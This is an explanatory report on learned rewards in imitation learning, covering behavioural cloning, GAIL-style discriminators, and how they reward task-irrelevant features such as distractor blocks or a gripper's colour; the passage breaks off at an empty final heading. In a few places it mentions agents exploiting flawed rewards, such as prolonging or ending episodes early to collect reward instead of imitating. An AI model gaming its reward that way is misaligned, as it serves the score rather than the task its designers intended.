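# How learned rewards generalise in imitation learning: adversarial and likelihood-based methods under distribution shift

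## What is a learned reward in imitation learning, and what can shift?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, called the imitator, learns a skill from recorded examples. An expert, usually a person operating a robot or an existing control program, produces the examples. The approach suits tasks that are easier to show than to specify. The usual alternative is to write a function that scores behaviour and let the agent raise its score by trial and error. But such functions are hard to design, and the agent can exploit their flaws to score well, as Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues warn in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026).

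Some methods fit a scoring function to the expert's demonstrations and then train the imitator to maximise it. This function is called a learned reward, or reward model. It is fitted to one set of data but scores behaviour from another, so its usefulness depends on how well it generalises.

### A robot arm and three blocks

*Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) describes a task that illustrates the main terms. A simulated robot arm has to lift a red block from a work space 35 centimetres square that also holds a blue block and a green one. The blue and green blocks have no bearing on success, so they are called task-irrelevant features, or distractors. A person steered the arm through the task 100 times with a hand controller, and each recorded run is a demonstration.

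Ten times a second, the arm's controller receives an observation x, made up of two small camera images and readings from the joints and gripper. It then issues an action a, which sets the hand's velocity and opens or closes the gripper. The state s is the full situation at that moment, and the observation may show only part of it. A policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. The environment's dynamics, P(s′ | s, a), give the probability of each next state s′ after the arm takes action a in state s.

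A reward is a number attached to each step. The hand-written reward for this task is 1 on every step at which the arm has solved it and 0 on every other step. The return adds the rewards up over an episode, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

If an arm lifts the red block after 50 of an episode's 200 steps and holds it there, its undiscounted return is 150. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy by trial and error to raise its expected return. This is slow with such a sparse reward, because an untrained arm hardly ever lifts anything and so gets almost no signal to learn from. In imitation learning, the imitator trains without the hand-written reward, which researchers keep for measuring the result.

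### Copying the actions

Behavioural cloning is the simplest way to use the demonstrations. It treats the expert's action in each state as the correct label and fits the policy by supervised learning, for instance by maximising the average of log π(a | s) over the expert's state-action pairs. Training requires no interaction with the environment.

When the cloned policy runs by itself, it can reach states that the demonstrations don't cover. Suppose the arm lowers its gripper a centimetre to the left of the red block. If the demonstrator never let the gripper get there, the demonstrations don't show what to do from that state, and the policy's output is little better than a guess. A bad guess takes the arm to a still less familiar state. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) distinguishes covariate shift, the mismatch between the states the expert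 visits and those the learner visits, from compounding error, the growth of small mistakes that results from it.

How fast the loss in return can grow with task length depends on the setting. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) restates the classic bound from Ross and Bagnell (2010). Let ε be the rate at which the clone picks a wrong action on the expert's own states, and H the number of steps. The clone can make its first mistake at any of the H steps, and a mistake can forfeit the reward on all the steps that remain, so the loss in return can reach the order of εH². Doubling the length of the task can then quadruple that loss. The paper also shows that the loss in return grows only linearly in H when the clone is trained with the logarithmic loss given above, the expert is deterministic, and the policy applies the same rule at every step.

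That reassurance holds best for discrete choices, such as moves on a board. For continuous actions, such as a robot arm's movements, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that a clone's error in use can exceed its error on the expert's data by a factor exponential in H. This can happen even when the expert is smooth and deterministic and the physics damps out disturbances. It is a worst-case result about smooth, simple policies. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough spread of states avoid the problem, and policies that commit to several actions at once may also avoid it.

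Another remedy is DAgger (2011), which runs the learner's policy, has the expert give the right action for each state the policy reaches, and retrains on the original data plus these new labels. This requires an expert to do the labelling, but one is often unavailable.

### Learning the reward instead

*Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) distinguishes behavioural cloning, which reproduces how the expert acts, from inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to identify why the expert acts that way. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward under which the expert's behaviour scores well, and reinforcement learning then finds a policy that maximises this reward.

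Compounding error is much less of a problem with a learned reward. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, which introduced GAIL, attribute this to the learned function ranking whole trajectories, whereas cloning fits single decisions. Jaegle, Sulsky and colleagues (2021), in *Imitation by Predicting Observations*, add that the imitator can learn from experience to recover from mistakes. If the gripper comes down to the left of the red block, for example, the arm can try different movements and will find that moving back to the right leads to more reward later.

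Practice in the environment matters as much as the learned reward. The exponential lower bound of Simchowitz and colleagues also applies to inverse reinforcement learning when the learner has only the expert's data and no further contact with the environment. For its robustness, reward learning therefore relies on trial and error, which can be expensive or unsafe on real hardware.

Learning a reward also means that the reward has to generalise, rather than the policy. An imitator in training reaches many states that no demonstration contains, and the learned reward has to score them sensibly. This is arguably easier than naming the right action, since the reward only has to rank a return to the red block above a drift away from it. But the demonstrations do not determine the reward, because many reward functions can explain the same optimal behaviour, as Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues note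 in *Learning from Observation* (2025). If the blue block happened to lie on the left in all 100 demonstrations, "red block up" and "red block up with blue on the left" would fit them equally well.

### Two ways to build the reward

Adversarial imitation, the family to which GAIL belongs, starts from a classifier. Researchers train this discriminator on a mixture of expert and imitator data, and its output D(s) estimates the probability that state s came from the expert. Żołna and colleagues turn that output into a reward with

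R(s) = −log(1 − D(s)).

If the discriminator gives a state a 10 per cent chance of coming from the expert, the policy receives a reward of about 0.1. The reward rises to 0.7 at 50 per cent and 2.3 at 90 per cent. The policy trains to collect more of this reward, then the discriminator trains again on the policy's new behaviour, and the cycle repeats. Many versions classify state-action pairs. GAIfO, a variant for when the expert's actions were not recorded, uses only observations.

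A likelihood-based reward starts from a generative model of the expert's behaviour. In its simplest form it is

r = log p(next observation | last observation),

where p is a model fitted to expert data only. Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues (2023), in *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, use a video model for p, condition it on several earlier frames, and freeze it before the imitator starts to train. Once the gripper has closed on the red block, the next frames in the demonstrations show the block rising. An imitator whose next frame shows the same thing gets a high reward, and one whose gripper lets go and wanders off towards the green block gets a low one.

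Jaegle and colleagues call a model of this kind an effect model. The dynamics models common in robotics predict the next observation from the last observation and the action. An effect model leaves out the action, so its predictions reflect both the expert's choices and the physics of the expert's environment. This is convenient when the demonstrations are plain video, but the model does not represent the expert's goals separately from the behaviour of the expert's equipment.

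### Occupancy and the log ratio

Two further quantities make it possible to compare these rewards. The occupancy of a policy is how often it visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted. Ho and Ermon define it as

ρ(s, a) = π(a | s) × Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s | π),

where the sum runs over all time steps t. An arm that dithers above the green block piles up occupancy there. Within a fixed environment each occupancy belongs to exactly one policy, so an imitator that matches the expert's occupancy has matched the expert's policy too. Change the dynamics, and the same policy will have a different occupancy.

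The log ratio is the logarithm of the expert's probability for some data divided by the imitator's probability for the same data. It is positive where the expert is the more likely source, negative where the imitator is, and zero where they agree. A discriminator estimates it indirectly. Write ρᴱ and ρᴵ for the two occupancies, scaled so that each adds up to one. If the training data contain equal amounts of both, the best possible discriminator is

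D = ρᴱ / (ρᴱ + ρᴵ),

and therefore

log D − log(1 − D) = log(ρᴱ / ρᴵ).

Where the expert's occupancy is four times the imitator's, D is 0.8 and the log ratio is log 4, or about 1.4. The reward −log(1 − D) equals log(1 + ρᴱ/ρᴵ), which is always positive but also increases with the occupancy ratio. In practice the discriminator never reaches this ideal, because training alternates between updating it and updating the policy.

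Generative models can supply a log ratio as well. Jaegle and colleagues fit one effect model to the expert and another to the imitator, and take as reward the difference

log pᴱ(next | last) − log pᴵ(next | last).

The form is the same as before, but the data are different. The occupancy of the state "red block in the air" depends on every route by which a policy might reach it from the blocks' starting position. The difference between effect models is conditioned on the last observation and compares only what comes next.

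### Three kinds of shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. For a cloned policy, the shift occurs in the policy's inputs. For a learned reward, it can occur in three separate situations, which affect different parts of the system.

A *setting shift* is a difference between the expert's setting and the imitator's. The robot may train under different lights or on a different surface from those in the laboratory where the demonstrations were collected, or it may pick up scratches in between. Burnwal and colleagues sort the deeper differences by type. The dynamics may differ because of a low battery, a heavier load or a mechanical fault. The body may differ, as when a human hand demonstrates for a gripper, and so may the viewpoint, as when a camera films the expert from across the room. All of these differences can affect the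 reward, because it comes from comparing the imitator with the expert. Any constant difference between the two settings lets a discriminator tell expert data from imitator data by something unrelated to lifting. A generative model of the expert must instead assign probabilities to observations unlike any in its training data.

A *training shift* is the change in the imitator's own behaviour as it learns. The arm flails in its first episodes, later hovers over the red block, and finally lifts it. This affects the parts of the reward that depend on imitator data, which are the discriminator in adversarial imitation and the imitator's effect model in the method of Jaegle and colleagues. A frozen model of the expert stays the same, while the observations it scores keep changing. Training shift occurs even when the two settings are identical, because the imitator's progress causes it. Żołna and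 colleagues point out that as the imitator improves, the features that matter for the task distinguish it less and less from the expert.

A *reuse shift* occurs after training, when someone optimises the finished reward again with a new task, body or dynamics. It affects the reward function itself, and there may be no demonstrations from the new conditions to correct it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a discriminator's reward carries over the training environment's dynamics because it is computed from occupancies, which by definition depend on those dynamics. If the arm is fitted with a heavier gripper that has to approach the red block more slowly and from another side, a reward for visiting the expert's states could penalise the only approach that works. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of models of how people travel,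 states that a learned reward transfers only if it has captured a stable preference rather than the congestion, opportunities or sensor faults of the city that supplied the data.

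## Why does a discriminator reward features that have nothing to do with the task?

A discriminator is trained only to distinguish expert examples from imitator examples. A reward built from its output will therefore favour any feature that separates the two data sets, whether or not it matters to the task. In a camera image, that feature can be the position of a block the arm never has to touch.

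### GAIL's objective

GAIL trains the policy π and the discriminator D against each other on a single quantity:

min over π, max over D:  E_expert[log D(s, a)] + E_imitator[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π)

Each E is an average over the state-action pairs in one data set. The first term rises as D gives expert pairs probabilities closer to 1, and the second rises as D gives imitator pairs probabilities closer to 0. H(π) is the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its actions are, and λ is the weight on that entropy. The discriminator's updates raise the whole expression, and the policy's updates lower it. Żołna and colleagues use this form. The original paper reverses the labels, so D is high for imitator data.

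For a fixed policy, the best discriminator is D = ρᴱ / (ρᴱ + ρᴵ), as given earlier. Ho and Ermon show that, with this discriminator, the policy minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two occupancies, apart from a constant and the entropy term. This divergence measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero only when they are identical. If the occupancies are identical, D is 0.5 everywhere and the two log terms add up to −log 4, about −1.39. If they do not overlap, the terms add up to 0. A difference in table colour moves the total towards 0 just as a difference in lifting does.

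Write ℓ for the log ratio. The best discriminator's logit, the number the network computes before converting it to a probability, equals ℓ, and the common reward becomes

−log(1 − D) = log(1 + exp(ℓ)).

Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) list the alternatives in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*. AIRL, a relative of GAIL, uses ℓ itself as the reward, and another common choice is log D, which equals −log(1 + exp(−ℓ)). All three rewards increase with ℓ, but they differ in how much they change for a given change in ℓ, and this difference matters a good deal.

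### Relevant features run out

In the first episodes of block lifting, a raised red block appears only in the expert's data. This feature separates the expert's data from the policy's very well, so the policy earns reward for producing it. Once the arm can lift the block, the raised block appears in both data sets and no longer separates them. Żołna and colleagues argue that the discriminator then has to rely on task-irrelevant features, because only those still lower its loss.

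*Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) considers the limiting case, in which the imitator is perfect. Only accidental peculiarities of the demonstrations can then reduce the discriminator's loss, and the reward for a successful episode can fall as low as the reward for a failed one. The "false negatives" are the imitator's successful episodes, because GAIL labels every imitator episode as a negative example.

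With unlimited data, the best discriminator against a perfect imitator outputs 0.5 everywhere. But a real discriminator sees a fixed set of demonstrations, and hardly any two camera images are identical, so a large enough network can memorise which images belong to the expert. The same problem had already appeared in generative adversarial networks, the image generators from which GAIL takes its two-player design. *Non-parametric estimation of Jensen-Shannon Divergence in Generative Adversarial Network training* (2017) shows that a constant discriminator, which gives the generator no direction for improvement, is an inevitable consequence of training on finite samples. *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) reports an experiment that froze a generator and trained a discriminator against it from scratch. The discriminator's error fell quickly towards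 zero, even when the generator had trained for 25 passes through the data and produced remarkably good images.

A discriminator can also become overconfident at the start of training, when the imitator is still bad. *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations* (2025) describes this as a key challenge of adversarial methods, because the policy gets no informative reward when every transition is easy to classify. The features that make classification easy may be relevant to the task, but they need not be. *PDM* (2026), a study of legged robots, attributes early overconfidence to a few features that easily separate the reference motions from the policy's own. Using physically feasible reference motions only slightly narrowed the gap between the discriminator's logits for the two data sets. When the reference data came from a policy with random noise in its actions, like the imitator's,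 every input feature contributed to the discriminator's judgements. This suggests that much of the earlier separation came from the imitator's noise, which has little to do with how a robot should walk.

### Where the harm comes from

A reward may still be useful even if an irrelevant feature affects it. The derivation below, which is this report's own, narrows down where the harm occurs.

Let s be the part of the observation that matters for the task and z an irrelevant feature, such as the colour of the table. Assume that z is independent of s and a within each data set, and that nothing the imitator does can change it. Each occupancy is then a product,

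ρᴱ(s, a, z) = ρᴱ(s, a) × pᴱ(z)  and  ρᴵ(s, a, z) = ρᴵ(s, a) × pᴵ(z),

and the log ratio is a sum:

ℓ = u + v, where u = log[ρᴱ(s, a)/ρᴵ(s, a)] and v = log[pᴱ(z)/pᴵ(z)].

The task term u depends on behaviour, while the offset v depends only on the irrelevant feature. Suppose the reward is the exact log ratio ℓ and every episode has the same length. The return is then the discounted sum of the u's plus the discounted sum of the v's. The second sum has the same expected value for every policy, so it doesn't change which behaviour is best, even if ℓ contains a lot of irrelevant information.

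One source of harm is saturation, the flattening of the reward at one end of its range. The common reward is log(1 + exp(u + v)), which is nearly flat when u + v is well below zero. Compare a state-action pair with u = 1, which the expert visits about 2.7 times as often as the imitator, with one where u = −1 and the proportions are reversed:

| Offset v | Reward at u = 1 | Reward at u = −1 | Gap |
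|---|---|---|---|
| +6 | 7.001 | 5.007 | 1.994 |
| 0 | 1.313 | 0.313 | 1.000 |
| −3 | 0.127 | 0.018 | 0.109 |
| −6 | 0.0067 | 0.0009 | 0.0058 |

At v = −6, the irrelevant feature is about 400 times as common in the imitator's data as in the expert's, and the gap in reward between good and bad behaviour has shrunk from 1.0 to about 0.006. The gap shrinks because the slope of the reward with respect to u equals D, which is close to 0 when the discriminator classifies all of the imitator's data as the imitator's with near certainty. The reward then hardly changes with behaviour.

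The table also shows that a positive offset does no such damage, but the imitator can't count on getting one. Averaged over the imitator's own data, v is never above zero, because the values of z that turn up there are by definition the ones typical of the imitator. (The average is minus the Kullback-Leibler divergence between pᴵ and pᴱ.)

Multiplying small rewards by a large number helps if v is the same on every step. But where the reward is nearly flat, it is close to exp(u) × exp(v), so the offset v acts as a multiplier. In the table, a step with v = 0 earns about 200 times as much as an equally good step with v = −6 when u = 1, and over 300 times as much when u = −1. If z varies between episodes, rescaling doesn't remove that disparity. Approximation error is also a practical limit. The agent of Żołna and colleagues predicts returns as probabilities over 21 values spaced ten apart, with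 γ = 0.99. A reward gap of 0.0058 on each of 200 steps adds up to a difference in return of about 0.5. The network can represent that difference by shifting a little probability from one value to the next, but its errors could easily hide it.

An irrelevant feature also makes the task term u harder to estimate, which harms every version of the reward, including ℓ itself. The discriminator learns from its classification errors, and on an imitator example the correction to the logit is proportional to D. With u near zero and no irrelevant feature, D is 0.5. With v = −6, D is about 0.0025, so the correction that would improve the estimate of u is about 200 times weaker. Once the discriminator can classify examples using an irrelevant feature, the task term may stay badly estimated for a long time.

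With finite data, the network can also learn an offset that doesn't exist. If the blocks' starting positions come from the same random process for expert and imitator, the true v is zero. But a network that has memorised the expert's 100 starting layouts will behave as if v were large and positive on those layouts and negative on all others.

Chirra and colleagues recorded log ratios in a simplified version of the game *Space Invaders* with no added distractors. Most lay between −1 and 0, with a tail down to about −2, where the behaviour was close to random. In that range they found the opposite fault in the common reward, which still gave near-random play a noticeable reward. They got better results from a function that is almost flat below about −1.8. A flat region can thus be useful when only bad behaviour falls into it, but an offset of −6 would put all behaviour there.

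The derivation assumes that the imitator can't influence z. When it can, maximising the reward includes optimising the offset. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (Ovinnikov and Buhmann, 2023) illustrates this with a classifier that tells cows from camels by their backgrounds. A camera operator guided by such a classifier might film a part of the scene with no animal in it. Similarly, an arm that can push the blue block could earn reward by pushing it to wherever it usually lay in the demonstrations. Here the irrelevant feature changes which behaviour earns the most reward, even if the log ratio is exact.

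### When episodes can end early

Fixed episode length also matters to the argument. If an episode can stop early, the policy influences how many rewards it collects, and a constant offset of v per step adds v times the number of steps to the return. With ℓ as the reward, a negative offset penalises every further step, so the best policy may be to end the episode quickly. A positive offset favours longer episodes, regardless of what the policy does in them.

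The usual rewards have such a bias even without an irrelevant feature. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) points out that −log(1 − D) is never negative, so it acts as a survival bonus. Its example has a start state, a middle state and a goal that ends the episode. The expert goes from start to middle to goal, while another policy returns from the middle to the start once before finishing. The ideal discriminator assigns a D of 1/2 to the step from start to middle and 2/3 to the step to the goal. The step back earns nothing because the expert never takes it. With γ = 0.99, the detour still returns about 2.4, against 1.8 for the expert's route, so the policy gains by delaying the end of the task.

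The alternative reward, log D, is never positive, so it has the opposite bias and penalises every step. AIRL's reward can be positive or negative, but Kostrikov and colleagues note that it is mostly negative early in training, when the discriminator easily separates the two data sets. They also note that agents commonly learn to end the episode instead of imitating. Chirra and colleagues suspect that the same cause explains why both rewards scored poorly on a set of small arcade games with episodes of varying length.

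### The extra blocks and the starting positions

Żołna and colleagues ran experiments on the red-block task that separate these mechanisms fairly well. Each experiment used 100 human demonstrations, and the discriminator saw single camera images without actions. Unless stated otherwise, the training images were randomly varied in brightness, contrast, cropping and rotation, which makes exact memorisation harder. Scores are out of 200, the number of steps in an episode.

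The first experiment compared lifting the red block on its own with lifting it when blue and green blocks were also on the table. Every method did satisfactorily on the plain task, but GAIL and its variants did much worse with the extra blocks. With random changes to the images, a version of GAIL that ends training episodes early once the imitator seems to be succeeding reached a best average score of about 165 on the plain task and about 30 with the extra blocks. Without those changes, its scores were about 115 and 5.

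Behavioural cloning, trained on the same kind of demonstrations, scored about the same with and without the extra blocks. This rules out the simplest explanation, that the clutter makes the red block too hard to see or the task too hard to learn from 100 examples. The methods differ because cloning predicts the expert's action, which the blue block's position does little to help with, while a discriminator predicts who produced the image, and the blue block's position can be decisive for that. Cloning can also learn spurious associations if an irrelevant feature happens to coincide with the expert's actions, but that evidently did not happen in this task.

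The next experiment tested whether the starting positions were the problem. Each training episode began with the blocks in a layout taken from one of the demonstrations, while evaluation episodes still began with random layouts. The extra blocks remained in view, but the discriminator could no longer tell from the first few images whether an episode came from the expert. From this control, Żołna and colleagues identify memorisation as a major cause of the problem. In the ordinary version, a discriminator can reach perfect accuracy by memorising 100 starting layouts, and its reward then carries no information about lifting. The control also limits the policy's practice to 100 layouts, all of which the expert has solved. The result would therefore only be suggestive on its own, but the discriminator's scores provide more direct evidence.

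### Demonstrations the discriminator had never seen

Żołna and colleagues collected 25 further demonstrations of the task with the extra blocks and kept them out of training. Because these also show a person doing the task properly, a discriminator that had learned what expert behaviour looks like should score them about as highly as the original 100. The discriminator from the early-stopping version of GAIL gave the training demonstrations almost the maximum score but the new ones only about 0.25, which means it classified them as the imitator's. A correct lift by a person therefore earned a reward of about 0.29 per step, less than the 0.69 for an image that the discriminator judges equally likely to come from the expert or the imitator. The researchers' own method, which forces the discriminator to be uninformative on chosen images such as the opening ones, gave the two sets nearly identical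 scores.

They also tested for memorisation by attaching two small classifiers to the discriminator's last layer of image features, without letting them influence the discriminator. One was trained to distinguish expert from imitator using first images alone. For the other, they split the demonstrations randomly into two halves and trained it to predict which half a demonstration came from. The split is unrelated to the task, so accurate predictions indicate that the features identify individual recordings. Both classifiers were more accurate on the ordinary discriminator's features than on the constrained discriminator's. We should not expect either accuracy to fall to 50 per cent, because the position of the red block is relevant to the task and also helps to identify a recording.

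This is strong evidence for the estimation problem, since the new demonstrations differ from the old ones in no way that matters. The problem seems to be more common with some inputs than others. *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games* (2018) ran a similar test earlier, measuring how often a discriminator classified unseen expert play as the imitator's. The ideal rate is 50 per cent, and anything higher indicates overfitting. In the driving game *Enduro*, a discriminator given a compact encoding of the screen and 1,024 frames of expert data overfitted less than one given raw images and about sixteen times as many frames. More data reduced overfitting in both games tested. It also improved the policies more than the encoding did, so this kind of overfitting was probably not the only thing limiting them.

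Memorisation may hardly matter when inputs are compact and behaviour is repetitive. *DiffAIL* (2023) trained discriminators on 4 trajectories of simulated walking and similar tasks, then tested them on 36 unseen ones. GAIL's discriminator recognised the unseen trajectories fairly well, though less well than the paper's own diffusion-based discriminator. The paper attributes this generalisation to the many similar state-action pairs in different trajectories. Strides in walking tasks are much alike, whereas three blocks scattered on a table form a new arrangement each time.

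### A gripper of a different colour

Memorisation is a failure to generalise, so more demonstrations or stronger regularisation (any general restraint on how closely a network fits its data) might cure it. Żołna and colleagues therefore tested a difference that generalises perfectly. In a harder version of the task with extra blocks, the gripper in the demonstrations had a different colour from the imitator's. The discriminator could then use the gripper's colour to classify every image correctly, including images it had never seen.

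GAIL made no progress, while behavioural cloning was again unaffected. The offset in the derivation is real here and as large as possible, because no imitator image ever contains the expert's colour. The true log ratio is therefore minus infinity on everything the imitator does, and the ideal reward is zero for good and bad behaviour alike. More data would only make the discriminator classify by colour with more confidence. For this reason, Żołna and colleagues argue that general-purpose regularisation can't solve the problem, and that the designer has to supply some information about which features are irrelevant.

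The failure is also a setting shift in its purest form, since nothing but the paint differs between expert and imitator.

### A discriminator that is always right

In the last of these experiments, Żołna and colleagues replaced the learned discriminator with an oracle that gives a reward of 1 to every expert image and 0 to every imitator image. The oracle is perfectly accurate on any data, but its reward does not depend on the agent's behaviour. This tests what an agent can learn from a fully saturated reward.

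On plain lifting, agents with this reward eventually reached about half the score of the constrained method. With the extra blocks they scored less than 5, which confirms that a perfect classifier can be a useless reward. *TAD* (2026), which trains robot policies on a teacher's trajectories, also allows for cases where discriminator accuracy and task success diverge.

The imitator gets a half score on plain lifting even though none of its actions receive any reward. This is probably because Żołna and colleagues also put the demonstrations into the agent's replay buffer, where each step has a reward of 1. The agent can learn from these records that states like the expert's are valuable, and generalise from there without any feedback on its own behaviour. If so, a good score on an easy task is weak evidence that the discriminator's reward is informative. Kostrikov and colleagues similarly point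 out that when the agent only has to keep going, the learning algorithm can often solve the task with any reward that is always positive, and a biased reward can give good results with no expert trajectories.

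## Can a discriminator be made to ignore irrelevant features?

Researchers have tried many ways to make a discriminator ignore irrelevant features. The simplest methods restrict the network without assuming anything about the task. Others use information about which features are irrelevant, either from the designer or from differences between groups of demonstrations. A third group of methods improves the discriminator or changes how its output is converted into a reward.

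### Limits that assume nothing about the task

A gradient penalty makes the discriminator smoother. It adds a term such as

λ(‖∇ₓf(x)‖ − K)²

to the loss, where f is the discriminator's output, ∇ₓf is its gradient with respect to the input, K is a target slope and λ is the weight of the penalty. If the slope never exceeds K, moving the input by a distance d changes the output by at most Kd. Mathematicians call such a function Lipschitz-continuous.

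Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2022), in *Lipschitzness is all you need to tame off-policy generative adversarial imitation learning*, argue that the discriminator's slope must be bounded when the imitator learns from stored experience of its earlier policies. Leaving the slope unconstrained gave the worst results of the options they compared. They attribute this to sharp jumps in the reward, which can compound over time steps into much larger jumps in the estimated return that a neural network has to fit. They also discuss a study of more than 500,000 trained agents by Orsini and colleagues (2021), in which common regularisers such as weight decay often did as well as a gradient penalty.

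Regularising the discriminator does not always help. Chirra and colleagues trained GAIL on three small arcade games, scaling scores so that 0 is random play and 1 is the expert. GAIL averaged 0.85 with no regulariser, 0.73 with a gradient penalty and 0.32 with spectral normalisation, which limits the discriminator's slope by rescaling its weights. Their agents learned only from fresh experience, so the argument about stored experience may not apply here.

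Limiting the discriminator's slope partly addresses the problem with irrelevant features. It keeps the discriminator from becoming arbitrarily confident, so the reward is less likely to go flat. But the limit applies to all features alike. Suppose the logit is a weighted sum of two features, the height of the red block and the position of the blue one. Suppose also that the discriminator maximises the gap between its average logits on expert and imitator data, while the length of its weight vector, √(w_red² + w_blue²), can't exceed K. Each feature's best weight is then proportional to the difference between its expert and imitator averages. If the two differences are equal, each weight is 0.71K. Once the imitator has closed nine tenths of the difference in the red block's height, the red weight is about 0.10K and the blue weight is almost K. Lowering K shrinks both weights but doesn't change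 their ratio.

Żołna and colleagues argue that strong regularisation would make the problem worse when the irrelevant feature is easier for the discriminator to use than the relevant one. When they tried spectral normalisation on the task with the extra blocks, it did slightly better than plain GAIL but still failed.

A variational bottleneck, which Peng and colleagues applied to imitation learning in 2018, limits the discriminator's information instead of its slope. The discriminator first turns each input into a noisy code, and a penalty caps how much information the code carries about the input on average. This discourages the network from storing the details of individual images. But describing where the blue block is takes about as much information as describing where the red one is, and the gripper's colour takes even less. If the two data sets are the same size and the gripper's colour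 always differs between them, the colour carries the same single bit of information as the label "expert or imitator". A cap tight enough to exclude the colour would also exclude nearly everything about the red block.

Data augmentation is a borderline case, because choosing the distortions requires an assumption about what doesn't matter. Żołna and colleagues randomly distorted their images, which makes memorisation harder but doesn't change the blue block's position relative to everything else. Someone could add a distortion that moves the block, but they would first have to know that the block is irrelevant.

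Among generic limits on the discriminator, fixed random features gave the best result. This method, proposed by Reed and colleagues in 2018, passes the images through a convolutional network with random, frozen weights and trains only a very small discriminator on top. Żołna and colleagues found that it did reasonably well with the extra blocks. Combined with early stopping of episodes, it beat behavioural cloning on that task, which no other GAIL variant managed. It still scored clearly below their own method and remained prone to spurious associations. A small discriminator on random features probably can't memorise 100 layouts very well. It would do little about a gripper of a different colour, since random filters pass on colour as readily as other features.

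All these limits face the same difficulty. To reward lifting, a discriminator must be able to locate the red block in an image, and a network that can do that can also locate the blue block. The labels "expert" and "imitator" don't indicate that either block is irrelevant.

### Showing the discriminator what is irrelevant

Żołna and colleagues use examples to indicate which features are irrelevant, so the designer doesn't have to list them. Their method, TRAIL (task-relevant adversarial imitation learning), uses two extra sets of images, called constraining sets, one from the expert's episodes and one from the imitator's. The designer chooses the images so that the sets differ only in irrelevant features.

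Write G for the usual GAIL objective on a batch of images:

G = Σ log D(expert image) + Σ log(1 − D(imitator image)).

The TRAIL discriminator maximises

G(ordinary images) − c × G(constraining images),

where c is either 1 or 0. Each update has four steps:

1. Draw a batch of ordinary expert and imitator images and compute G on them, as in GAIL.
2. Draw a batch from the two constraining sets and measure the discriminator's accuracy on it, counting an image as "expert" if D is at least 0.5.
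3. If the accuracy is 50 per cent or more, set c to 1. Otherwise set c to 0.
4. Adjust the discriminator to raise the whole expression.

Suppose the discriminator D outputs 0.9 for a constraining image from the expert and 0.1 for one from the imitator. G for this pair is 2 log 0.9, or about −0.21, so subtracting it adds 0.21 to the objective. If both outputs move to 0.5, G falls to about −1.39, and subtracting it adds 1.39. Subtracting G therefore favours a discriminator that cannot tell the two images apart.

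The switch c matters because the reversed term has no upper limit. Without the switch, the discriminator could keep increasing this term by labelling the constraining images wrongly with ever more confidence, and it would learn the same spurious association with the sign reversed. The switch removes the term as soon as accuracy drops below 50 per cent, so accuracy should stay around that level.

The simplest constraining sets are the opening images of each episode. The arm has hardly moved by then, so they show the gripper's colour, the lighting and the blocks' starting layout, but little or no task behaviour. Żołna and colleagues used the first 10 images in every task, which is between half a second and a second of robot time. In tests on two tasks, using 1 to 20 images worked well, and performance declined gradually beyond 20, probably because later images already show the expert reaching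 for something and the constraint then trains the discriminator to ignore that too.

The alternative is to run a random policy in both the expert's setting and the imitator's. This produces aimless movement that differs between the settings only in irrelevant ways, but it still requires access to the expert's setting. The two versions performed about equally well on the hardest task, which combined the extra blocks with a gripper of a different colour. Both took longer to overtake behavioural cloning than on the easier tasks.

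### Stopping episodes before they succeed

As the imitator improves, relevant features stop distinguishing it from the expert. TRAIL also includes a separate remedy for this, which is to end training episodes early once they seem to be succeeding. Images of a lifted block then remain rare in the imitator's data and continue to identify the expert. TRAIL restarts an episode when the discriminator's score has been above its median for that episode so far for 10 steps in a row.

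Żołna and colleagues compared this adaptive rule with two others on lifting a block, putting it in a box and stacking it. Stopping on the basis of the true reward worked best, but that reward isn't available in imitation learning. Stopping after a fixed number of steps could work very well if tuned, but no single number suited all three tasks. The adaptive rule reached human performance on all of them.

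Early stopping needs no information about which features are irrelevant, but it does nothing to remove them. It is also partly circular, because the rule relies on the score of the discriminator it is meant to protect. If that score mostly reflects the blue block's position, it is a poor indicator of when the arm has succeeded.

### How well TRAIL worked

The table gives each method's approximate best average score, out of 200, on the red-block task in the first 12 hours of training. Both methods use early stopping, so the constraining sets are the only difference between them.

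| Task | Data augmentation | GAIL with early stopping | TRAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red block alone | Yes | 165 | 155 |
| Red block alone | No | 115 | 165 |
| With extra blocks | Yes | 30 | 180 |
| With extra blocks | No | 5 | 10 |

With the extra blocks and augmentation, the constraining sets raised the score from about 30 to about 180. Small differences in the table probably mean little, since TRAIL did better with the extra blocks than without them. But when the images were not augmented (bottom row), TRAIL failed almost as badly as GAIL.

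One possible explanation is that the constraint applies only to the opening images, while the reward has to work throughout the episode. A network that can memorise exact images could treat the 1,000 opening images of the demonstrations as exceptions and still use the blue block's position everywhere else. Augmentation makes the opening images harder to memorise, so the network has to stop using the block's position altogether, which also changes its output on later images. If this is right, a method that relies on constraining sets also needs some generic regularisation.

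TRAIL reached the expert's level on four further tasks without added distractors: lifting, stacking, stacking with a toy banana, and inserting a block. GAIL failed on all four. GAIL with early stopping did worse than TRAIL on each and failed completely at insertion. An agent trained with the true reward and the same demonstrations in its memory solved only lifting. The learned reward was therefore more useful for training than the true one, presumably because it gives credit for partial progress. All of these results come from simulation.

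### When constraining sets can't be built

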